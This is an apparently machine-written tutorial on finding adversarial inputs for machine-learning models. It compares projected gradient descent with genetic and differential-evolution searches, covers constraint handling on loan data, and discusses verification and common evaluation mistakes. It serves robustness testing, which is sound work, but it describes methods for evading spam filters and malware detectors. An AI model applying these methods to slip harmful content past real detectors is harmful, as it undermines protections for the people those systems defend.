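# Population-based and gradient-based search for adversarial inputs under constraints

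## What an adversarial input is and how the two kinds of search look for one

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that satisfies a stated set of constraints and makes the model fail. It is usually an ordinary input with a small change, such as a photograph that a classifier no longer recognises after someone alters its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Most papers call these inputs adversarial examples. Researchers first studied them as a security problem in spam filters and malware detectors, and now also use them to measure robustness, which is how stable a model's output is when its input changes slightly.

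Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used images of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes computed for a specific model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy on those images to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. So the change has to point in the right direction, and finding that direction is an optimisation problem, which is why the search procedure is called an optimiser. Two families of optimiser are common. Constrained gradient search follows the model's derivatives, while population-based search evolves many candidates using only the model's outputs.

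### The problem in symbols

The usual statement is short:

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ F

Here x is the original input and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse by the tester's measure. F is the feasible set, the set of all inputs that the constraints allow. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary methods, use this form with slightly different letters.

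For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (red, green and blue values for each pixel), and δ is a list of 3,072 changes. L could be minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. F could contain every image whose values stay between 0 and 1 and each differ from the original by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε. This example uses the max norm, which measures a change by the size of its largest entry, so F is a box around x.

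*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) gives a tabular example, a search for malicious PDF files that a detector would pass as harmless. Suppose the detector receives each file as a row of keyword counts. Then x is the row for a known malicious file, δ is what the tester adds to each count, and L rises as the detector's output moves towards "harmless". Removing content from such a file is impractical, so F contains only rows in which no count has gone down and the total distance from x stays under a limit.

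Some researchers, including Szegedy and colleagues, instead look for the smallest δ that makes the model fail. Anyone who can solve the problem for a fixed budget ε can close in on the smallest budget that works by repeating the search with smaller and larger values of ε.

### Why a linear model needs no search

Suppose a model computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3 from three features and approves an application when s is above zero. The input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) has a score of 0.5, so the model approves it, and we assume this is correct. Each feature can change by at most ε = 0.1.

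Each feature contributes to the score independently, so the worst change can be found one feature at a time. It lowers the features with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight, using the whole budget on each, which gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.55 to −0.05, and the model now refuses. In general, the worst change is −ε·sign(w), where w is the list of weights, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. At ε = 0.09, the score can fall by only 0.495, which leaves it just above zero, so no adversarial input exists. The exact threshold is 0.5/5.5, or about 0.091.

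Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out this closed form and pointed out that many tiny changes add up to a large one in high dimensions, because the budget per feature stays the same while the total effect grows with the number of features. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on the worst-case digits at ε = 0.25. They then applied the same rule to neural networks in the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear around x and sets δ = ε·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input number. The method is exact for a linear classifier of this kind, but for a network it is a guess, though often a good one.

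The guess can go wrong because a network bends. An optimisation problem is convex when, roughly, any point that no small move can improve is also the best point overall. (For a maximisation this requires a concave objective, one that curves downwards, which is why Mądry and colleagues call their problem non-concave.) Two nonlinear units are enough to break the property. Suppose that around some x, with a single feature and ε = 1, the loss is

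L(x + δ) = max(0, −δ) + 2·max(0, δ − 0.3)

and that the model fails when L exceeds 1.2. The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. A search that starts at δ = −0.1 and climbs will move left and stop at δ = −1, where L is 1 and the model still works. From δ = 0.1 it will not move at all, because the loss is flat there. From δ = 0.5 it climbs to δ = 1, where L is 1.4, and finds the adversarial input. The point δ = −1 is a local optimum, and the starting points from which a search ends there form its basin. The basin of the better optimum takes up everything to the right of 0.3, which is 35% of the allowed range.

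### What each family does

Constrained gradient search uses the derivative of L with respect to every input number. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives, 3,072 for the small colour image. The search keeps one current candidate, and perhaps also the best one so far. Each iteration computes the derivatives at the current candidate, takes a step in a direction that increases L, and moves the result back into F if the step has left it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), does this by projection, which moves the candidate to the nearest feasible point. If each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query, an iteration uses at least two.

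Population-based search uses only the value of L, or another score the tester can compute from the outputs. It keeps a set of candidates and, in each generation, picks the better ones as parents, makes new candidates from them, and decides which candidates survive. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical genetic algorithm for images. It starts from copies of x with random noise inside the budget. Each generation carries the best image over unchanged and picks pairs of parents at random, with better images more likely to be chosen. It builds each child by taking every pixel from one parent or the other, adds noise to some of the pixels, and clips the result to the budget. The other well-known choice is differential evolution (DE), which builds new candidates from scaled differences between existing ones. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su,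 Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses DE with 400 candidates for at most 100 generations, or up to about 40,000 forward passes per search.

### Local or global, gradients or outputs

Whether a search is gradient-based or population-based is separate from whether it is local or global, and from whether it is black-box. People often use "gradient-based" as if it meant "local", and "population-based" as if it meant both "global" and "black-box". A tester who confuses these properties can easily pick the wrong tool.

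A search is local or global depending on how much of F it explores. A local search improves one candidate by small moves and ends in the basin where it started. A global search spreads its candidates over the feasible set. This doesn't guarantee a good result, since a population can also crowd into one basin and stay there. Su and colleagues chose DE partly because they expected it to be less subject to local optima than gradient descent. That expectation is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the model.

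A tester with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and so can compute derivatives, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. (Some recent authors prefer the terms open-box and closed-box.) *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes different degrees of black-box access: the model may return all class probabilities but allow few queries, return scores only for the top few classes, or return only labels. The paper's method was tested against an image classifier at ε = 0.05, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target each time. When it could read every probability, it succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% and needed a median of 2.7 million queries. A tester with white-box access can also run an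 optimiser that ignores the derivatives.

PGD with restarts is a gradient method, but it is no longer purely local because each restart begins a new run from a different, usually random, starting point. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains that the random start is meant to keep the search from getting stuck in a local optimum. In the one-feature example, a single random start reaches the good basin with probability 35%, while ten independent starts reach it at least once with probability 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 98.7%. These probabilities are a best case, since real inputs have thousands of dimensions and the good basin may be far smaller.

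Evolution strategies cross over from the other side. Ilyas and colleagues used one that draws n random directions uᵢ around the current candidate, evaluates the model at each, and computes

g ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ L(x + δ + σuᵢ)·uᵢ

where σ sets how far out the samples lie. Directions in which the loss is high get more weight, so g estimates the gradient. They then passed g to ordinary PGD. This optimiser needs only outputs and samples a population at every step, but between steps it keeps a single candidate and moves it locally. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, proved that for smooth objectives, with unlimited samples and suitably scaled settings, such a strategy approximates gradient ascent. With a larger σ it is not quite the same thing, though. At δ = 0.1 in the example above the true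 derivative is zero, but with σ = 0.5 the estimate averages about +0.27 and points towards the better optimum. With σ = 0.01 it is practically zero again.

| | Uses derivatives | Uses outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Local | PGD from one start | PGD on a gradient that an evolution strategy estimates |
| Spread over the feasible set | PGD with many random restarts | Genetic algorithms, DE |

Gradient methods came before evolutionary ones. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces work on evading machine-learning systems back to 2004, when Dalvi and others showed that limited changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues published their gradient search against nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient optimiser, to find adversarial inputs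 for deep image networks. The fast gradient sign method followed in 2014 and a stronger set of gradient methods by Carlini and Wagner in 2016. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made PGD with random starts the reference method. Evolutionary methods developed from 2017, although Roith and colleagues note an earlier use of particle swarms, a related population method. Su and colleagues posted their DE search in October 2017, the evolution-strategy estimate appeared that December in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), and GenAttack followed in May 2018.

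### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Anyone can check an adversarial input that an optimiser returns, regardless of how the optimiser found it. One forward pass confirms that the model fails, and a comparison with the constraints confirms that the input lies in F. If the search finds nothing, F may contain no adversarial input, or the search may have started in the wrong basin, stalled in a flat region, or run out of queries, and we can't tell which from the empty result alone.

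Researchers once thought defensive distillation was a promising way to train robust networks, because existing optimisers failed to find adversarial inputs for the networks it produced. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), built better optimisers and found adversarial inputs that the earlier optimisers had missed.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find inputs with a much higher loss for those networks. Even so many runs do not exclude an isolated, much higher maximum, as they acknowledge, because every run used the same gradient-based rule to move.

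Every search gives an upper limit on robustness. Suppose a model handles 1,000 test inputs correctly and PGD finds adversarial inputs for 300 of them. The model is then robust on at most 70% of the inputs. If DE finds adversarial inputs for another 40 of the remaining 700, the limit drops to 66%, and further searches can't raise it. Likewise, the smallest successful change that any optimiser has found is an upper limit on the true minimum distance, which may be much smaller.

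A lower limit requires an exact verifier, which, given enough time, returns for every input either an adversarial input or a proof that F contains none. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls this a complete verifier. In the one-feature example, each ReLU is either on or off, and once those states are fixed the loss is linear, so its maximum lies at an end of the piece. Checking the ends of the three pieces gives 1, 0 and 1.4, which proves that the worst case is 1.4. A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Tjeng and colleagues reduced the number by first proving that many units stay on, or stay off, throughout F. They left the rest to a solver for mixed-integer programs (problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). For one digit classifier at ε =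 0.1, they proved that adversarial inputs exist for 4.38% of the test samples and for none of the others. Across the robustly trained networks that they tested, the verifier also found more adversarial inputs than a strong gradient method did.

The obstacle is that exact verification is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites an early verifier that could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 units, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes a choice between approximate bounds and more computation.

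Approximate, or incomplete, verifiers also give valid lower limits on the smallest adversarial change, because they certify an input only when they have a proof. They leave other inputs undecided, and their limits can be far below the smallest change an attack finds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two on ten digit images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified limit was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that PGD found. With a fivefold gap, a PGD result of 0.10 means the true minimum is between 0.02 and 0.10.

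## Writing down the objective and the constraints

Before running either kind of search, a tester has to decide what number the optimiser should maximise and which inputs it may return. These decisions can matter more than the choice of optimiser. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran ordinary PGD on a network that predicts which loans will go unpaid. PGD changed the network's decision for 22.2% of the applications, but all of the altered applications broke rules of the data, such as the formula that links a loan's instalment to its amount, so the true success rate was zero. A population-based search that took the rules into account succeeded on 97.48%. This gap doesn't show that gradient-based search is worse, because only the population-based search used the rules.

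### Fixed budget or smallest change

A search with a fixed budget gives a yes or a no for each test input, while a smallest-change search gives a distance. For a model with two classes, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write the smallest-change problem as

minimise ½‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y·f(x + δ) < 0

where ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, or its L2 norm. The sign of f is the predicted class and y, which is +1 or −1, is the correct one, so y·f is negative when the model is wrong. Each entry of g is a rule of the data, written as a quantity that must not exceed a limit in b.

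The smallest-change form gives more information per input, because the distances it finds give the success rate at any budget. If the distances for five inputs are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30, the success rate is 40% at a budget of 0.05, 60% at 0.1 and 80% at 0.2. The fixed-budget form suits a test whose limit is set by something outside the test, such as the known error of a sensor. It also lets the search keep raising the loss after the model fails. A smallest-change search stops just past the point of failure, where rounding a single feature may restore the correct output.

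### Cross-entropy or score difference

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The earlier image example used the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's score is higher by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). The slope is −0.12 at m = 2 and about −0.000000002 at m = 20. Cross-entropy therefore saturates, giving almost no gradient on the inputs that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence.

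PGD can still work with a small gradient if it uses only the signs of the derivatives, but it fails if the computer has rounded the gradient to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 17, and a loss computed from p is then exactly 0. This hurts population-based search too, because candidates with a loss of 0 tie and selection among them becomes random. Carlini and Wagner found that defensively distilled networks produce scores large enough to cause this problem, which helps explain why earlier gradient methods failed on those networks.

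The score difference avoids it:

L = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

The loss L is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is above zero exactly when the model is wrong. Its slope with respect to the margin is −1 however confident the model is. If a tester can see only probabilities, they can use the difference of the log probabilities, which equals L unless the probabilities have been rounded.

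With more than two classes, the objectives can also rank candidates differently. Suppose the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.40 and six wrong classes 0.10 each on one candidate, while on another it assigns the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.46. Cross-entropy is higher for the first candidate (0.92 against 0.80), even though the model classifies the first correctly and misclassifies the second. The score difference correctly ranks the second higher (+0.02 against −1.39).

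### Regression models and a trusted solver

A model that predicts numbers has no wrong class, so the tester has to choose what to measure its output against. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, studied this choice for neural operators. These are networks that take a whole function, such as the initial speed of a fluid at every point, and return another, such as its speed some time later. They serve as fast substitutes for numerical solvers. With F for the model and G for the solver, Sun compared three objectives:

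L₁ = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the change from the clean prediction

L₂ = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, the distance from the solver's answer for the original input

L₃ = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, the error against the solver's answer for the changed input

Only L₃ measures error. The correct answer usually changes when the input does, so a perfect model could have large L₁ and L₂ even though its L₃ would be 0 everywhere.

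Sun ran gradient searches on 50 inputs for the Burgers equation, a simple model of one-dimensional flow. Each objective had the same L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps. Sun then ran the solver anew on every final input to measure the error.

| Objective of the search | Final mean squared error, in millionths |
|---|---|
| No search (clean inputs) | 102 |
| L₁ | 96 |
| L₂ | 94 |
| L₃, with the solver's output held constant in the derivative | 92 |
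| L₃, with the full derivative | 273 |

Three of the four searches ended at inputs where the model was slightly more accurate than before. A tester who used only L₁ could have mistaken this for robustness.

The poor result for L₃ with a constant solver output shows that the derivative needs as much care as the objective. Suppose the model's output exceeds the solver's by 0.1, and that the model's output rises at a rate of 2 with the input while the solver's rises at a rate of 3. Raising the input by 0.05 shrinks the error to 0.05, and lowering it by 0.05 widens the error to 0.15. The full derivative of half the squared error is 0.1 × (2 − 3) = −0.1, so the search correctly lowers the input. If the tester treats the solver's output as a constant, the derivative is 0.1 × 2 = +0.2, and the search raises the input, which shrinks the error.

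Full L₃ also had the highest mean error in Sun's main comparisons on Darcy flow (seepage through porous ground) and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. But when Sun tried partial derivatives for Navier–Stokes, a search that ignored some of the paths through the solver reached a mean error of 330 at the largest budget, against 325 for full L₃. At that budget, full L₃ was the best of seven variants on only 3 of 20 inputs. The difference in means is small compared with the spread between inputs, but it shows that using the exact derivative doesn't guarantee that a local search will find the largest error.

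Gradient steps on L₃ are slow when they use its full derivative. One step on a batch of 50 Burgers inputs took 0.008 seconds with L₁, 0.17 seconds with L₃ when the solver output was treated as constant, and 0.63 seconds with the full derivative of L₃. Many solvers provide no derivatives at all, and estimating them one coordinate at a time takes two solver runs for each number in the input, or 131,072 runs per step on a 256 by 256 grid. Population-based search needs only the value of L₃, which takes one solver run per candidate. This is an advantage for any model whose trusted reference is not differentiable, such as a network that replaces a heat-exchanger simulation.

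L₁ and the gradient of its square are both zero at δ = 0, so a gradient search that starts from the unchanged input never moves. The search needs to start from a small random change instead.

### The rules an input must obey

Consider an interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months with an instalment of 500. The data must satisfy instalment = amount / term. A gradient step that lowers the instalment to 450 and leaves the rest alone breaks this rule, since 12,000 / 24 is still 500. Real loans follow a longer formula. With a monthly interest rate r and a term of T months, the instalment is

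amount × r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

which is 564.88 for this loan at 1% a month. The loan data of Simonetto and colleagues have 47 features, with 94 range limits, 19 fixed features and ten rules that link features to each other. Seven of the ten are nonlinear.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes masking, clipping, rounding and projection as common ways to handle such rules. The table below applies these and similar methods to the loan.

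| Rule | Example | Simple treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Amount between 0 and 40,000 | Clip to the nearest limit |
| Norm ball | Scaled change no longer than 0.2 | Shrink the change |
| Number of changed inputs | At most three features differ | Keep the three most useful changes |
| Whole number | Term in months | Round |
| Category | Home is rented, owned or mortgaged | Pick one permitted value |
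| Fixed feature | Date of birth | Block every change to it |
| Equation | Instalment = amount / term | Recompute one feature from the others |

A norm ball needs particular care with tabular data, because the changes it allows depend on how the tester scales the features. If every feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.2 lets the amount change by up to a fifth of its range, or 8,000, when no other feature changes. A small distance can also involve a large change in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed", which changes only one feature but may make a refusal correct.

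Categorical variables and limits on the number of changes are awkward for gradient methods, since a derivative describes small changes and a categorical variable can only jump between values. Sun handled both in the Darcy experiments, where each grid cell has a permeability of either 3 or 12 and the search may flip at most K cells. The method multiplies each cell's derivative by the actual jump, +9 or −9, to predict the gain from a flip, then flips up to K cells with the highest positive predictions. The predictions can be wrong for jumps this large, but the solver receives only valid inputs. Population-based searches often encode a sparse change directly as a short list of positions and new values.

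### Keeping a gradient search feasible

PGD's projection step uses these formulas for a range from lᵢ to uᵢ and for an L2 ball of radius ε around x:

zᵢ → min(max(zᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ) and δ → δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

If the budget uses the max norm, the budget and the ranges both define boxes. Their intersection is also a box, so a single clip gives the exact projection.

An L2 ball and a box are harder to combine. Suppose x = (0, 0), ε = 1, the first feature may not exceed 0.5, and a step has landed at (2, 2). Projecting onto the ball gives (0.71, 0.71), and clipping then gives (0.5, 0.71). The opposite order gives (0.24, 0.97). Both points are feasible, but the nearest feasible point to (2, 2) is (0.5, 0.87). An attack can find it by scaling δ, clipping the result, and adjusting the scale factor until the clipped change has length ε. Projecting and clipping once each is often good enough in practice,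 although clipping last can leave part of the budget unused. Here, the change (0.5, 0.71) has a length of only 0.87.

Equations raise a different difficulty, because the result of projection depends on how the variables are scaled. If the term stays at 24, the loan rule is linear and projection has a simple formula. Projection moves the broken candidate, with an amount of 12,000 and an instalment of 450, to 11,997.92 and 499.91. This is the nearest valid loan in currency units, but it undoes almost the whole step. If the tester first divides the amount by 40,000 and the instalment by 2,000, projection gives about 11,508 and 479.51.

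Penalty methods leave the candidate unchanged and subtract a penalty for broken rules from the loss. Simonetto and colleagues translate rules into penalties automatically. The penalty for a ≤ b is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. If two rules must both hold, their penalties are added, and if either is enough, the smaller penalty is used. The broken loan gets a penalty of |450 − 500| = 50 before scaling. Their version of PGD combined such penalties with a repair step and succeeded on 9.85% of the loan applications, compared with zero for ordinary PGD. It found no adversarial inputs on botnet data with 360 rules between features, which they attribute to the many penalty gradients pointing in different or opposite directions.

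The weight of a penalty is hard to set. Suppose the model fails only when a single feature changes by at least 1, and we look for the smallest such change δ by minimising ½δ² + ½ρ(1 − δ)², where ρ is the weight. The minimum is at δ = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.9 for ρ = 9 and 0.99 for ρ = 99. The change stays below 1 for any finite weight, and the search has to take tiny steps when the weight is very large.

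An augmented Lagrangian solves this by adding a second term, λ(1 − δ). After each minimisation, the multiplier λ increases by ρ(1 − δ), so it keeps growing until the condition is met. With ρ fixed at 9 and λ starting at 0, successive minimisations give δ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The error shrinks tenfold each round without any increase in ρ.

Nishad and colleagues give every rule j its own multiplier λⱼ and weight ρⱼ, and treat the condition that the model must be wrong in the same way. Each iteration takes one gradient step on δ and then updates the multipliers by

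λⱼ ← max(0, λⱼ + ρⱼ(gⱼ(x + δ) − bⱼ))

so that a multiplier grows while its rule is broken and falls back towards zero when the rule holds with room to spare. At set intervals the method also raises the weights of the rules that are still broken, up to a cap.

On loan data with 300 iterations, this method succeeded on 45.2% of inputs, compared with 19.4% for MoEvA2, the population-based search of Simonetto and colleagues, and 0% for PGD. Nishad and colleagues then allowed 625 iterations and gave MoEvA2 a population ten times as large. With these settings, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% of the loan inputs and this method on 56.6%, while the two were within about a percentage point on the other four data sets. MoEvA2 took about six times as long per iteration on the loans, so the ranking depends on how much computation the tester allows. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and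 colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to searches for the smallest change under several distance measures, and reports competitive results with similar or less computation than existing methods.

Sequential quadratic programming handles equations more directly. Near the current candidate it replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and each rule with a linear one, solves this simpler problem for a step, and repeats. Take the loan rule in the form instalment × term = amount. For small changes, and with the amount fixed, the linear version is

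24 × (change in instalment) + 500 × (change in term) = 0

Lowering the instalment by 50 therefore requires 2.4 extra months. This gives 450 × 26.4 = 11,880, which is 120 short of the amount because the true rule is curved. The next iteration corrects most of the error. The method works well with tens or hundreds of smooth features, but its usual implementations need too much memory and computation for large images because they store and solve systems involving every pair of variables.

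A change of variables removes a constraint from the search. For the loan, the optimiser can search over only amount and term and compute the instalment from them, so every candidate satisfies the equation. By the chain rule, the gradients for amount and term then include the instalment's effect on the loss. To keep pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w. But tanh is nearly flat close to its limits, so the search slows down there, and good adversarial inputs often lie at the limits.

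### Keeping a population feasible

Population-based search can use the same change of variables and the same clipping to ranges. It can also handle constraints that have no derivative, because it only has to check whether each candidate satisfies them.

The crudest method is rejection, which discards every infeasible candidate and draws another. It works when most candidates are feasible but fails when a constraint is an equation. For example, if the instalment can be any amount up to 2,000 in whole cents, only one value in about 200,000 matches a given amount and term. Repair is more efficient because it accepts the new amount and term and recomputes the instalment from them.

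Penalties work without derivatives, but the weight still affects which candidate ranks higher. Suppose candidate A has a loss of 2.0 and a total violation of 0.5, while B has a loss of 0.8 and violates no constraint. If the score is the loss minus the weighted violation, A ranks above B with a weight of 1, where it scores 1.5, but below B with a weight of 3, where it scores 0.5.

Kalyanmoy Deb's feasibility-first ranking, from 2000, needs no weight. It places every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, then orders feasible candidates by highest loss and infeasible candidates by smallest violation. B therefore always ranks above A. The weakness is that it ignores the loss when comparing an infeasible candidate with a feasible one. If the first population contains the original input, which is feasible, every infeasible candidate ranks below it, even one that could reach a good region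 across a gap in F.

Treating violation as a further objective keeps such candidates in the search for longer. MoEvA2 minimises the model's score for the correct class, the distance from the original input, and the total violation. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, and the search prefers candidates that no other candidate dominates. A and B can both survive under this rule, since A has the higher loss and B the smaller violation. However, the search spends some of its effort on useless compromises. For example, the unchanged input has zero distance and zero violation, so nothing can dominate it, even though the model classifies it correctly. Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless start from copies of the original input, because this worked better in preliminary trials than starting from random examples.

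### Repair, rounding and the final check

Either kind of search can repair the loan whose instalment has fallen to 450, either by keeping the term and lowering the amount to 24 × 450 = 10,800, or by keeping the amount and lengthening the term. Since 12,000 / 450 = 26.67, the term becomes 27 months and the instalment 12,000 / 27 = 444.44. The model may respond differently to each of these loans, and neither is the input for which the search computed its gradient. Lowering the amount also makes the loan easier to repay, so if the model now approves it, the approval may be correct.

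Repair works best inside the search, where later steps can make up for what it undoes. Simonetto and colleagues also tried repairing only at the end. They ran PGD without the constraints, then used a mathematical solver to find a nearby input that satisfied them. On the botnet data, the solver found a valid input every time, but the network classified all of them correctly. FENCE, a gradient method for constrained data, instead updates related features together during the search. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts it among the methods that cover the most types of constraint.

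Rounding can also undo a success. Suppose the model wrongly approves the 12,000 loan whenever the instalment is below 455, and the budget allows the term to change by at most 2.5 months. A search that treats the term as continuous finds 26.4 months and an instalment of 454.55, which the model approves. But a valid loan must have a whole number of months. At 26 months the instalment is 461.54 and the model rejects the loan, while 27 months would exceed the budget.

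The equation needs a stated tolerance. Twenty-seven instalments of 444.44 add up to 11,999.88, so a check for exact equality would reject an ordinary loan. "Equal to the nearest cent" is a sensible rule, but the optimiser could exploit a tolerance of several per cent.

A single candidate must meet all the conditions. In the loan experiment, the penalty version of PGD found inputs that satisfied the rules and the budget for 61.68% of the applications and inputs that fooled the network for 22.03%, but it found a single input that did both for only 9.85%. The same validator should therefore check each final candidate from every optimiser in original units. It should round the candidate as the real system would, test every rule, measure the change from the original input, and run the model again on the rounded input.

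## Running a constrained gradient search and spotting its failures

A mistake in a gradient search usually makes the model look more robust than it is, because the search misses adversarial inputs. PGD, the standard method, is simple, but a poor choice of loss, starting point, step size, number of steps or number of restarts can make it miss even adversarial inputs that are easy to find.

### One step of PGD

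PGD repeats a single update:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α·dₖ)

Here xₖ is the candidate after k steps, α is the step size, P is projection onto the feasible set F, and dₖ is the step direction, computed from the gradient g of the loss at xₖ. If the budget uses the max norm, dₖ is sign(g), which moves every feature with a nonzero derivative by the full α. If it uses the L2 norm, dₖ is the unit vector g/‖g‖₂. Each choice increases the loss the most for a step of size α in its norm, as long as the loss is roughly linear over the step.

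A full run goes like this:

1. Start from x or from a random point in F.
2. Run a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get its gradient.
3. Take the step and project the result onto F.
4. Save the new candidate if it is the best so far.
5. Repeat from 2 until the steps run out, then return the saved candidate.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.95), and ε = 0.1 in the max norm. F then runs from 0.40 to 0.60 for the first pixel and from 0.85 to 1 for the second, since brightness can't exceed 1. If the current candidate is (0.57, 0.90), its gradient is (3, −4), and α is 0.04, then the signs are (+1, −1) and the step gives (0.61, 0.86), which projection clips to (0.60, 0.86). If the loss were linear, it would rise by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25.

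With an L2 budget of 0.1, the same gradient gives the direction (0.6, −0.8), and the step leads to the point (0.594, 0.868). This point is about 0.125 from x, so projection shrinks the change to length 0.1, and the new candidate is about (0.575, 0.884).

Neither version uses the length of the gradient. A search that instead multiplies α by the raw gradient may barely change the input when the gradient is small.

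Saving the best candidate also matters. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last candidate, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

### Loss, start, steps and restarts

The loss is the first thing to check, because no other setting helps if its gradient is zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that PGD can fail because of the scale of a model's scores. They divided the scores of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of its decisions. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD much more successful.

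The score difference from the previous section doesn't saturate in this way, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If the scores are (10, 6, 2) and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss.

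Running the search with at least two losses is worthwhile. On one detector of adversarial inputs, Pintor and colleagues reduced robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the search) to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The detector gave nearly equal scores to all classes, so the denominator of DLR became extremely small.

At least some runs should use a random start. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a random start can reduce the size of the change needed by 10%. It also moves the search away from x, where a network's gradient may be unusually unhelpful.

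Step size and number of steps belong together. In a max-norm box, each feature has a range of 2ε, from ε below its original value to ε above it. One step moves the feature by at most α, so N steps move it by at most Nα. A search that should be able to get from any starting point to any other point in the box therefore needs

N·α ≥ 2ε

The reach check tests whether a search has enough steps to cross the constraint region. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the box is 2ε = 16/255 wide, so crossing it from one face to the opposite one takes at least 8 steps. Eight is enough only if every step goes the same way, so a sensible step budget is several times larger. The same rule applies to an L2 ball, whose diameter is also 2ε.

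Published tests have failed this check. One evaluation that Pintor and colleagues repeated used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. The attack started from x and could move a pixel by at most 0.030, so it couldn't reach even the nearest face of the box. The defence, a group of networks trained to make different predictions, had 48% robust accuracy in this test and 0% after 100 steps. By contrast, *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, used 40 steps of ε/10, giving a reach of 4ε, twice the width of the box.

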